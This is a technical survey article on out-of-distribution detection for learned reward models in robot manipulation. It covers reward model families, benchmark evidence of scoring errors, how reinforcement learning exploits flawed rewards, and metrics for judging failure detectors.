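# Out-of-distribution detection for learned reward models in robot learning

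## Learned reward models and what it means for a state to be unfamiliar

In robot learning, a reward model is a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour on a task, usually from camera images and a written instruction. It replaces scoring rules that engineers would otherwise write by hand for each new task. Its scores are most trustworthy in states that resemble its training data, but a working robot keeps reaching states that do not. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising these states while the robot is running, early enough for a person or program to discount the score, stop the arm or take over. It might also give early warning of failure, because policies, the learned controllers that move the robot, often enter unusual states shortly before they fail.

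### A cup, a shelf and two models

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The policy receives the latest camera images and the instruction, and outputs the next short sequence of arm movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which start as pretrained models of images and text and are trained further to output actions. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from the arm's starting position until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

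The reward model receives the same instruction and the images from the rollout. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define it as a map from a sequence of observations o and a task instruction c to one number per time step:

R(o₁, …, o_T; c) → (r₁, …, r_T)

Each reward r measures how well the behaviour so far fits the instruction. The policy π(a | o, c) maps an observation o and the instruction c to a probability distribution over upcoming actions a. Even when the two models take the same inputs, they may have been trained on quite different data.

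The meaning of a reward model's output depends on its training targets. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used reward model whose main output is a running estimate of task progress, from 0 to 1. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the middle frame has a target of 0.5. These targets are convenient but not always accurate, since they keep rising even while the demonstrator stands still with a cup in the gripper. Failed attempts have no such natural target, and Robometer trains on them mainly through comparisons, learning to rank a successful video above a failed one.

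### What reward models return, and who uses it

Progress is only one kind of output a reward model can give. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods into five families by the question the output addresses. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to the cup, showing how an accurate model's output should change when the cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the shelf.

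| Family | Question | Typical output | Desired change when the cup slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Success label or failure probability | Failure probability rises |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is the task? | Number from 0 to 1 | Number falls |
| Relative | Which of two states, actions or executions is better? | Preference, or signed change between two states | Change is negative |
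| Temporal Value | Which stage is this, how long is left, what return can the policy expect? | Stage, seconds remaining or expected return | Seconds remaining rise; expected return may hardly move |
| Hybrid | Several of these | Several outputs | Each output as above |

One example of an Outcome model is SAFE (Gu et al., 2025), a detector trained on successful and failed rollouts to produce a running failure score. ProcVLM, an Absolute Progress model, writes out the remaining actions before it gives a progress figure. Robo-Dopamine, a Relative model, compares an earlier state with a later one and returns a signed step between −1 and 1. RynnValue, a Temporal Value model, returns the number of seconds to completion. Robometer, a Hybrid model, has progress, success and preference outputs on one shared network.

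If the policy nearly always picks the cup up again, a slip reduces expected return only slightly, so a model that predicts expected return may be correct even if its output stays level after the slip. A monitor that waits for the score to drop therefore assumes a type of reward model whose score falls when the robot loses progress.

During training, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected reward that the reward model assigns to its rollouts. Engineers also use reward models to choose among candidate actions at run time and to filter demonstration data. In monitoring, the policy stays fixed and the score determines whether a person should step in. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a frozen copy of Robometer in this way, handing control to a human when predicted progress falls or stalls.

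These uses tolerate different errors. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that selection needs only the right ordering of candidates, whereas monitoring needs an output that changes when the failure happens. Training is the most demanding use, since the policy learns to reach states that the reward model scores too highly. If the model gives full marks to a cup balanced on the edge of the shelf, that error suppresses one alarm in monitoring, but in training it can produce a policy that balances cups on edges.

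### Unfamiliar to which model?

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that there is no generally agreed definition of OOD data. They distinguish two ideas that the term often covers. A distribution shift is a difference between two populations of data, such as images from the laboratory and images from people's kitchens. A model's domain of competence is the set of individual inputs on which its predictions deserve confidence. A rare input can lie outside that domain even without a distribution shift, because a finite training set contains few examples of rare cases.

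For a detector that has to decide moment by moment, it is useful to define OOD for individual inputs. A state is OOD if it is unlike the training data of a particular model. Calling a state OOD is meaningless without naming the model, because training data differs between models. For example, a cup lying on its side is OOD for a model if every cup in its training data stands upright. If a policy was pretrained on broad data and then fine-tuned on one task, one should also specify which of the two data sets the state is being compared with.

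A "state" here includes the earlier frames and the instruction as well as the latest image. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that progress depends on what has already happened. If a cup is on the table, the arm may not have picked it up yet, or may have just dropped it. For a reward model that takes video as input, a state may therefore be unfamiliar because ordinary frames appear in an unusual order, or because an ordinary video comes with an unusual instruction.

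A state can be unfamiliar to the reward model but familiar to the policy. Tian and colleagues criticize many reward models for learning mostly from successful demonstrations. Ayalew and colleagues (2024) note in *PROGRESSOR* that early in reinforcement learning, the policy's actions are close to random and lead to observations unlike the expert videos the reward model relies on. The policy, however, trains on those rollouts. Interactive teaching can create the same mismatch. In Reward-DAgger, the policy retrains after each round on new human corrections, including recoveries from dropped objects, while the reward model stays fixed, so each round may add states that appear only in the policy's data.

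The reverse case, where a state is familiar to the reward model but not to the policy, is at least as common for large reward models. Robometer's training set holds more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. A policy fine-tuned on fifty clean demonstrations of the cup task may have no data on a toppled cup, while the reward model has plenty. This is favourable for monitoring because the score may remain reliable when the policy's actions no longer are. That isn't guaranteed, though, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues themselves say that deployed reward models frequently face trajectories far from their training distribution.

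Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

- The state is unfamiliar to the reward model, which is a reason to distrust the score.
- The state is unfamiliar to the policy, which is a reason to distrust the next actions.
- The task is going to fail, which is a reason to intervene.

SAFE computes its failure score from the policy's internal features, so a state that distorts those features can corrupt both the actions and the score. A reward model that takes in only images and text avoids this dependence, though a blocked camera would still hurt both the reward model and the policy.

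### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's score can also be doubtful for reasons unrelated to unfamiliarity. Epistemic uncertainty, which does reflect unfamiliarity, comes from a lack of relevant training data. If the training data include ceramic mugs but no transparent glasses, the model's score for a glass on the shelf is uncertain in this sense, and training on videos of glasses would help.

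Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind one collects. For example, if a camera sits below a shelf and the front edge of the board hides the base of a cup, a stable placement looks the same as one about to topple. More videos from that camera would not help distinguish them, but a second camera would. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point more generally, noting that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that more samples cannot. In the real-robot videos that Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled, over a third of single camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence about the task. An OOD detector could work perfectly and flag none of these views, because an image with a hidden cup base may closely resemble the training data.

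More data removes epistemic uncertainty only if the data are relevant, so the usual shorthand for it, "the part that more data removes", needs care. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. A hidden fair coin flip fixes the label at one input, X = 1. All training data come from another input, X = 0, where the labels are random regardless of the coin. Data from X = 0 reveal nothing about the coin, so one full bit of uncertainty about X = 1 remains however many such data are collected. A single observation at X = 1 would remove that uncertainty. Reward models are closely analogous, with successful placements as X = 0 and a cup lying on its side as X = 1. Another hundred thousand successes may not make the fallen cup's score any more accurate, while a few labelled drops may make it much more accurate.

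### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Take familiarity to the policy first, and set it against the outcome of the rollout.

| | The rollout succeeds | The rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the policy** | Usual cup, usual place, clean grasp and placement | A routine missed grasp: in a setup just like the demonstrations, the gripper closes beside the handle and time runs out |
| **Unfamiliar to the policy** | New lighting changes the colours in the image, and the cup still reaches the shelf | A box blocks much of the camera's view, and the arm releases the cup in mid-air |

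Every cell has real examples. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran the VLA policy OpenVLA on five simulated household tasks, with 100 rollouts per condition. It failed 43 times with unaltered images and 83 times with a black rectangle over part of the image. It never failed when the colours were shifted, but that result is hard to reconcile with 43 failures on normal images and should not be relied on.

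*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on lighting, with success rates from a simulated benchmark that makes controlled changes to the scene. New lighting lowered the success rate of the VLA policy π0 from 94.2% to 79.6%, so most rollouts still succeeded, but it lowered OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 8.1%. The lighting cell of the table therefore describes some policies but would be badly wrong for others.

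Mahato and Ren's counts also allow a rough estimate of how well unfamiliarity predicts failure. Across the 100 normal and 100 occluded rollouts combined, a detector that flagged every rollout with the black rectangle and no others would catch 83 of the 126 failures and miss the other 43, about a third. It would also flag 17 of the 74 successes. Its failure predictions would be mediocre even though it detects the shift perfectly, so better detection of the rectangle could not improve them.

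An OOD flag is therefore evidence of coming failure, but the strength of that evidence depends on the policy and the kind of change. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes the approach as resting on an intuition that policies tend to fail in OOD situations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They argue that recent policies can often tolerate a brief period of unfamiliar observations, but that several in a row are likely to compound errors in the actions until recovery becomes impossible. Failure can also cause the unfamiliarity. A dropped cup may look unlike anything in the training data because the failure has already happened, in which case the flag is correct but too late to warn of the drop.

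Methods combine the signals in opposite ways. According to Li and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger, a method for deciding when a robot should request help, estimates novelty and risk separately and calls a human if either is high. It therefore sometimes interrupts people over harmless novelty. Römer and colleagues instead raise an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. Their rule avoids alarms when the lighting is new but the policy's uncertainty is low, but it misses cases where the policy is wrong and its uncertainty is low.

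### From a score to a warning

An OOD score is a number, computed at each step, that should rise as the state becomes less like the named model's training data. A threshold is the level at which the score counts as an alarm, and a flag occurs when the score crosses it during a rollout. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) shows a towel-folding robot whose score spikes above the threshold when the fold goes wrong. Builders set the threshold using calibration rollouts held out from training.

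Failure onset is the moment when the event that ruins the task first occurs. Lead time is the failure onset minus the time of the first flag. If the score crosses its threshold 11 seconds into the rollout and the cup slips at 14 seconds, the lead time is 3 seconds. If the flag comes at 15 seconds, the lead time is −1 second, which means the flag came after the failure. Detection time is the time from the start of the rollout to the first flag. In the first case it is 11 seconds, or 0.37 of a 30-second limit. A detector that flags every rollout in the first second has a very short detection time but is useless, because its flags don't distinguish failures from successes.

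Failure onset is the hardest of these quantities to determine. A slip happens at a visible moment, but a missed grasp may be harmless if the arm tries again and succeeds, so whether the first miss ruined the task becomes clear only later. A stall has no sharp beginning. Mahato and Ren take the first drop, wrong-object event or stall in a failed rollout as the onset, use the time limit when none occurs, and discard such events from successful rollouts. Li and colleagues judged precise onsets too difficult to label by hand and instead report detection time on failed rollouts. This measures how long after the start of the rollout the alarm came, but not how much time remained before the failure.

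## How reward models misjudge unfamiliar states

An OOD detector is most useful when the reward model gives a high score to a state that deserves a low one. If a robot has dropped a cup on the floor but the progress estimate is still 0.9, nobody has a reason to check, whereas a wrongly low score would prompt someone to look. Wrongly high scores have several causes, and only some involve states unfamiliar to the reward model.

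### How a failing state gets a high score

ReWiND, a progress model trained on successful demonstrations, shows the mechanism in a simple form. For a demonstration of T frames, Tian and colleagues write its training loss as

Σₜ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²]

where rₜ is the model's output at frame t, and rₜ⁻ is its output at frame t of a synthetic failure made by altering a successful video. The first term uses the same elapsed-time target as Robometer. The second pulls the output towards 0 on the altered video.

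Squared error is smallest when the output equals the average target over all training frames that the model does not distinguish. In successful cup demonstrations, an open gripper backing away from the shelf appears only near the end, so the average target for such frames might be 0.95. If the policy lets go of the cup too early and the gripper then backs away as usual, a model that has come to rely on the gripper will still return about 0.95. The successful videos could not have corrected this, because in every one of them the cup was already on the shelf when the gripper backed away.

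Failed attempts would break that link, but robot datasets contain few of them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe the large public collections as heavily skewed towards success. To train their reward model, also called RoboReward, they created failure examples from successful videos by swapping the instruction for one the robot had not carried out or by cutting the video short. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that each such method teaches a model only the specific distinction it creates. ReWiND's rewound videos teach a model to give backward playback a low score, but real failures, such as dropping a cup, happen forwards in time. Swapped instructions teach it to tell one task from another, but when a cup is put on the wrong shelf, the task is right and only one spatial relation is wrong.

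The loss also does not directly constrain the output for states unlike any training video, because it is a sum over training frames. Two networks can reach the same loss while one returns 0.1 for a toppled cup and the other returns 0.9, and the loss penalizes neither for being confident about that unfamiliar state.

Training on failures reduces these problems but does not remove them. Robometer's training data include many failures, yet Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, found similar errors when they applied Robometer to rollouts on a Franka arm. On a failed pour that a human annotator graded 0.4, its progress estimate rose to 0.77 based only on the cup's motion. On a cup-stacking task, it returned about 0.5 before any cup had moved because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Reinforcement learning with that score as the reward cut the policy's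 success rate from 45% to 5%, each measured over 20 trials.

### Misspecification and misgeneralisation

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward fails in new settings. Reward misspecification means the model learned the wrong rule from its demonstrations. For example, a person who steers a coffee cup away from a laptop may want liquids kept away from electronics, but the model may learn to avoid laptops. Out-of-distribution misgeneralisation means the model gives unreliable outputs for inputs unlike its training data, even if it learned the right rule for that data. For example, a reward learned from packing a paintbrush for an art class may give an arbitrary score to packing molding clay.

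OOD detectors are best suited to detecting misgeneralisation. Misspecification is harder to detect, because a model that has learned the wrong rule can give a wrong score with high confidence even when everything in the state is familiar. For example, if the demonstrations also contained a camera, carrying coffee over it involves no new object, and a learned rule to avoid laptops would not lower the score.

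Even for misgeneralisation, detection depends heavily on how the detector measures similarity. Amin and colleagues compared new objects with training objects using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image or a text. A toothbrush and a broomstick were close to the paintbrush, while molding clay was far from it. An OOD score built on such embeddings would correctly flag the clay but miss the toothbrush, which the reward model might then score as if it were a paintbrush. Choosing the similarity threshold using the test labels did not fix this, because each setting reduced errors on one kind of confusing object but increased them on another. These tests compared isolated objects rather than frames from a rollout, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

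### Twenty-seven evaluators on real failures

The broadest evidence on how often these errors occur comes from RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that Liang, Lin and colleagues built alongside their survey. It holds 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, and none of the failures were staged. Annotators time-stamped each completion, each failed attempt and each time the robot undid something it had achieved. A set of rules turned these events into a reference score for the task's state over time, which falls when progress is lost. The annotators also labelled whether each camera view gave sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence about the task, and rated only 28 videos insufficient.

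Four contrast suites separate real achievement from the cues that usually come with it.

| Suite | What it contrasts | Example of the hard case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Motion with and without its effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Score effective wiping higher |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Right and wrong object, place or order | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score the right basket higher |
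| Persistence/Reversal | An achievement that lasts and one that does not | The robot shelves a book, then knocks over the shelf | Lower the score at the loss |
| Visibility | One execution from a good view and a poor one | The wrist camera faces a drawer front and misses the placement inside | Abstain or report more uncertainty |

The 27 evaluators are 19 versions of 14 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities over fixed answers. The best evaluators' final scores are quite good at identifying the most complete execution of a task. Across 28 tasks, the execution with the highest final score from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

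Monitoring depends on how the score changes during the rollout, and the results there are much worse. Liang, Lin and colleagues took 17,381 one-second steps on which the task state changed and checked whether each evaluator's output moved in the same direction. The task state fell on 1,702 of these steps, or 9.8%. In the table, recall is the share of those falls on which the output also fell, and precision is the share of the output's falls that matched a fall in the task state. The last column shows value-order correlation, a popular measure for evaluating progress models, which the next subsection explains.

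| Evaluator | Recall of falls | Precision of falls | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% | 0.807 |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% | 0.832 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% | 0.695 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 47% | 17% | 0.915 |
| TOPReward | 50% | 11% | 0.379 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown pairs of frames | 36% | 33% | n/a |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown whole videos | 24% | 74% | 0.898 |
| Elapsed time only | 0% | n/a | 1.000 |

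Random guesses would have a precision of about 10%, so TOPReward's 11% means a fall in its score carries almost no information. RoboReward's score changes too rarely, staying the same on 73% of the steps. The test may somewhat understate how well these models would work as monitors, because a practical alarm can wait for a drop or stall that lasts several seconds. Still, it shows that a single downward step in most of these scores is poor evidence of a setback.

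The cause of the fall made a large difference. Of the 1,702 falls, 863 ended a failed attempt, 704 followed a drop or a failed release, 66 followed the loss of something already achieved, 54 followed a placement at the wrong destination and 15 followed an action that had no effect. Recall for each cause has to be compared with how often the evaluator predicts falls in general, because an evaluator that predicts falls at random half the time will catch about half the falls from every cause.

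By this comparison, the general-purpose models responded to drops but barely to wrong placements. When shown whole videos, they detected 12% to 39% of the falls after drops, while predicting a fall on under 4% of all steps. They detected at most 6% of the falls after wrong placements. Robometer's recall of wrong placements was 19 percentage points above its general rate of predicting falls, among the best results, but no specialised model detected more than half of these falls. The figures for wrong placements are rough because there were only 54 such falls. Robometer detected 55% of the falls after lost achievements, but all 66 of those falls came from seven executions.

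A second measure, false credit, is the share of failed executions whose final score reaches the median for completed executions of the same task. On the 34 failed executions in the two suites on missing effects and broken constraints, false credit was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B. VLAC-Cut had the best balance of precision and recall on falls among the specialised models given one camera, so a model can respond relatively well to setbacks and still score a wrong outcome as highly as a completed task. Even evaluators with low false credit sometimes made this error. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the progress estimate from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rises to 1.

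None of the 27 models could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. On 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of steps when they compared pairs of frames. This was partly because the prompt required an answer of +1 or −1 and ruled out abstaining. When the same models scored whole videos, their outputs on these views stayed nearly constant, which is arguably the sensible response. The specialised models' own interfaces don't allow them to abstain either. A flat score could therefore mean either that the robot is making no progress or that the camera cannot see the progress.

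### Why elapsed time gets a perfect score

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures how closely a model's outputs follow elapsed time on successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues compute the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two for each video, then average the results. Their control does not use the images and returns t/T at every frame, where t is elapsed time and T is the video's length. Because T is constant within a video, the correlation between t/T and t is exactly 1 on every video, so no learned evaluator can score higher.

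The same control never lowers its output, so it misses every setback, and it ends every execution at 1, so it cannot rank a success above a failure. VOC does not penalise either defect because the test contains no failures. Many progress models also use t/T as their training target. For these models, a high VOC mostly confirms that they fit their labels on the kind of video where those labels are right.

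Real models show the same gap in a milder form. RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest score for detecting falls. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised models, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls. On executions that went backwards or ended incomplete, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state. The typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05, so these models do not merely track time. Still, a published VOC is little help in predicting whether a model's score will drop when an object falls.

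### Optimising a policy against a flawed score

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, measured how far reinforcement learning exploits such errors. They fine-tuned policies in simulation against frozen reward models and judged outcomes by the simulator's record of what had moved. In their main task, the policy is told to open the middle drawer and succeeds by opening it at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if that drawer opens more than 20 mm further.

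The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run lasted 40 iterations of 126 rollouts. The Robometer runs used only the model's success probability at the last frame as the reward, while control runs used the simulator's true measure of task completion.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
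|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The last increase is well within the margin of error, so the learned rewards caused the growth in wrong-object failures. The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm, where wrong-object failures occurred in 24.2% of trials with Robometer-trained policies, 10.0% with policies trained on true completion and 8.3% with the starting policy (120 trials per group).

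An engineer running the two usual checks would have noticed nothing. Task success rose, and Robometer seemed to separate successes from failures well. Its AUROC, the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts, where 0.5 would be chance. But this figure is an average over very different failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, most of which made little progress, so

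0.850 ≈ (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Robometer easily ranked successes above the other failures, but it did little better than a coin toss against the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a standard result. If training maximises reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy assigns each rollout τ a probability

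π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. Under Robometer, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though opening the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than opening the right one. On a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used a version of this rule before training and correctly predicted which of three arrangements would produce more wrong-object stacks under Robometer. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and vanished in the other two.

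In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. They measured performance by success rate, which also rose in the drawer experiment, so the two results need not conflict. On a real robot, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a weaker correlation of at most 0.40 over 15 combinations of reward model and task, which was not statistically significant.

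Wrong-object failures made up about 17% of the starting policy's failures and about 34% after Robometer training. If Robometer then also serves as the monitor, twice as large a share of the failures will be the kind it has trouble distinguishing from success. An OOD score probably wouldn't help, because opening the upper drawer looks much like opening any drawer. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still rated rollouts that opened the middle one higher. The model seems to fail at connecting the words to the right object, which can happen even when both are familiar.

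### More bad data, or better uncertainty?

If reward models cannot tell good behaviour from bad, one response is to train them on more examples of bad behaviour. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Tian and colleagues argue that laboratories and companies should collect and release recordings of failed, clumsy and even hazardous robot behaviour, most of which is now filtered out or withheld.

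Their evidence comes from comparing human rankings of real rollouts with those of three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, in this case GPT-5, to score frames. On picking and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool use, they matched people on only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot must lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hits the bowl, but all three models still give high rewards.

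Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding low step-by-step scores for those videos brought gains of about 10% even on tool use and pouring. The result supports their position, but it covers only one of the three models and comes from prompting rather than training.

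They also answer the objection that the field should improve uncertainty estimates rather than gather failures. They reply that a false positive is bad behaviour with a high score, so its frequency is extremely hard to calibrate from good behaviour alone. This seems right, but an OOD detector can still be useful. Successful rollouts are enough to set a threshold that few successes will cross, but not to estimate how many failures will also stay below it. The drawer experiment suggests that this number could be large.

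### Which errors an OOD score could catch

None of these studies ran an OOD detector on the errors it found, so the answers below are inferences from how each error arises. They apply to a detector that scores how unfamiliar a state is to the reward model, not to the policy.

| Error | Example | Could an OOD score catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary score for something new | Molding clay appears after training on paintbrushes | Yes, unless the score's features place the new object close to an old one |
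| Missed accident | Nuts spill outside the plate while the reward rises | Often, if the training data held few accidents; a small spill may change too little of the image |
| Wrong rule | The model learned to avoid laptops, not to keep liquids away from electronics | Only where the state also happens to be unfamiliar |
| Wrong object or destination | The cup stands on the wrong shelf | Probably not from images alone, since the cup, the shelf and the placement all look familiar; a score that compares the image with the instruction has a better chance |
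| Motion without effect | The watering can tilts but the plant stays dry | Unlikely, because the frames differ from a success only in a small area |
| Credit kept after a reversal | The shelf falls over and the score stays up | Yes, if the aftermath looks strange; if it looks like an ordinary starting scene, only a score that takes in the earlier frames could |
| Credit for the starting scene | Some cups are already stacked before the robot moves | Unlikely, because stacked cups are common in videos of stacking |
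| Missing evidence | The camera does not show whether the object is in the drawer | Yes for a blocked lens; no for an ordinary view that happens to miss the outcome |

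## Scoring a detector for accuracy and earliness

One can test whether an OOD score catches a reward model's errors by running the detector on recorded rollouts and comparing its flags with what happened. The result depends on what counts as a correct flag and how the metric accounts for the flag's timing. These choices vary between papers, so values reported under the same metric name are often not comparable.

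### Ten attempts with a cup

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts to put the cup on the shelf, each limited to 100 steps, and four of them fail. The detector flags an attempt if the score exceeds a threshold of 0.60 at any step.

| Failed rollout | Highest score | First flag | Failure onset | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | step 40 | step 60 | +20 steps |
| B | 0.80 | step 66 | step 70 | +4 steps |
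| C | 0.70 | step 75 | step 50 | −25 steps |
| D | 0.40 | never | step 80 | none |

The highest scores in the six successful rollouts are 0.75, 0.55, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the detector flags one success.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 0.75. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of successes that it flags, here 1/6 or 0.17. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successes that it does not flag, here 5/6 or 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, here 0.79. When failures are rare, a detector can have high ordinary accuracy without flagging anything. If 95 of 100 rollouts succeed, such a detector has an ordinary accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

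Balanced accuracy does not tell an operator how far to trust a flag, though. Three of the four flags here are real failures, but that share, the precision, depends on how often the policy fails. If only 5% of attempts failed, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of

(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.17) ≈ 0.19

and about four flags in five would be false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out what this costs when every alarm stops the attempt and resets the scene. With the failure rates of the policies they tested, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could flag only 2.0% to 3.3% of successes before the needless resets outweighed the time saved.

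AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success. A whole rollout's score is usually the highest it reaches at any step, as in *SAFE*. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a failure and a success, and the failure scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

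The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the fraction of successes that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of failures. With only four failures, reaching 95% requires catching all four. Catching rollout D requires a threshold just under 0.40, which also flags three of the six successes, so the false positive rate is 0.50. An uninformative detector would score about 0.95.

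### Novelty labels and failure labels

These calculations score the detector on whether it flags failures, but an OOD detector could also be scored on whether it flags unfamiliar states. Suppose rollouts A, B, C and the flagged success took place on a patterned tablecloth that is missing from the training data, and the other six on the usual bare table. The detector has then flagged every rollout with the tablecloth and no others, so the same flags give a balanced accuracy of 1.00 for novelty and 0.79 for failure.

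Römer, Kobras and colleagues therefore sort test rollouts into four groups, by outcome and by whether they had deliberately changed the scene. A good failure predictor should score successes in changed scenes lower than failures in unchanged ones, whereas a pure novelty detector would tend to score those successes higher.

Novelty labels also need to specify which model the state is new to. If the detector is meant to show when to distrust the reward model's score, the most direct label is whether the score was wrong, rather than whether there was novelty or failure. This requires a reference score for each moment, such as those from the human annotations in RRM-Bench-1K.

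### Counting frames or counting rollouts

Treating each step as a separate test case gives a false positive rate (FPR) that is a poor guide to how often the robot will interrupt someone. A detector scores every step, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm in one rollout. With an FPR of 1% per step and independent errors, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of successful 100-step rollouts. Real errors come in clusters, so the true figure would be lower, but the per-step rate alone doesn't determine how much lower.

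Scoring by frame is more useful when the moment of change is known exactly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, introducing a sensor or control fault at step 166 of flights lasting up to 500 steps. Every later step counts as novel. Comparing scores before and after the fault can inflate AUROC, because many scores drift upwards during a normal flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, averaged an AUROC of 0.90 this way. Applying the same labels to flights with no fault still gave it 0.81.

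The remedy is to compare each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a clean flight that started identically. With this control, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.54, barely above chance. The same control would make sense for robot arms, because the last seconds of any manipulation task may look less like most of the training data than the approach does.

The benchmark also includes two measures suited to sequences. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the next flag, with a miss counted as all the remaining steps. Segment precision and recall count each unbroken run of flagged steps as one detection, so a single long alarm doesn't count as hundreds of correct answers. A detector can rank well and still flag faults very late. The detector with the best matched-time AUROC, 0.87, had an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because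 its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data.

Delay after a novelty is also different from lead time before a failure. If a towel falls into view at step 30, the detector raises a flag at step 40 and the cup drops at step 60, the delay is 10 steps and the lead time is 20.

### Measuring how early a flag came

Normalised detection time divides the step of the first flag by the length of the rollout or by the time limit. The main disagreement is about misses. SAFE averages over all failed rollouts and counts a miss as 1, which gives

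(0.40 + 0.66 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.70

for the cup example. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, average only over the failures that the detector caught. They number steps from 0, so the last of 100 steps is step 99, and they divide by 99. The result is (40 + 66 + 75) / (3 × 99) ≈ 0.61. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also leaves out misses but divides by the length of the rollout.

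Leaving out misses can make a worse detector look faster. If the example detector had also missed B and C, its detection time over caught failures would improve from 0.61 to 0.40. With misses counted as 1, it would worsen from 0.70 to 0.85.

Both conventions leave out successful rollouts, so a detector that flags every rollout immediately still looks perfect. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues therefore rank detection times only among detectors whose true positive and true negative rates are both at least 0.4.

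Timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), which Römer, Kobras and colleagues proposed, combines accuracy and time in one number. The 2026 paper on flow-based policies gives the formula as

TWA = ½ [ (1/N_fail) Σₙ (1 − DTₙ) + TNR ], with DTₙ = tₙ / (T_max − 1)

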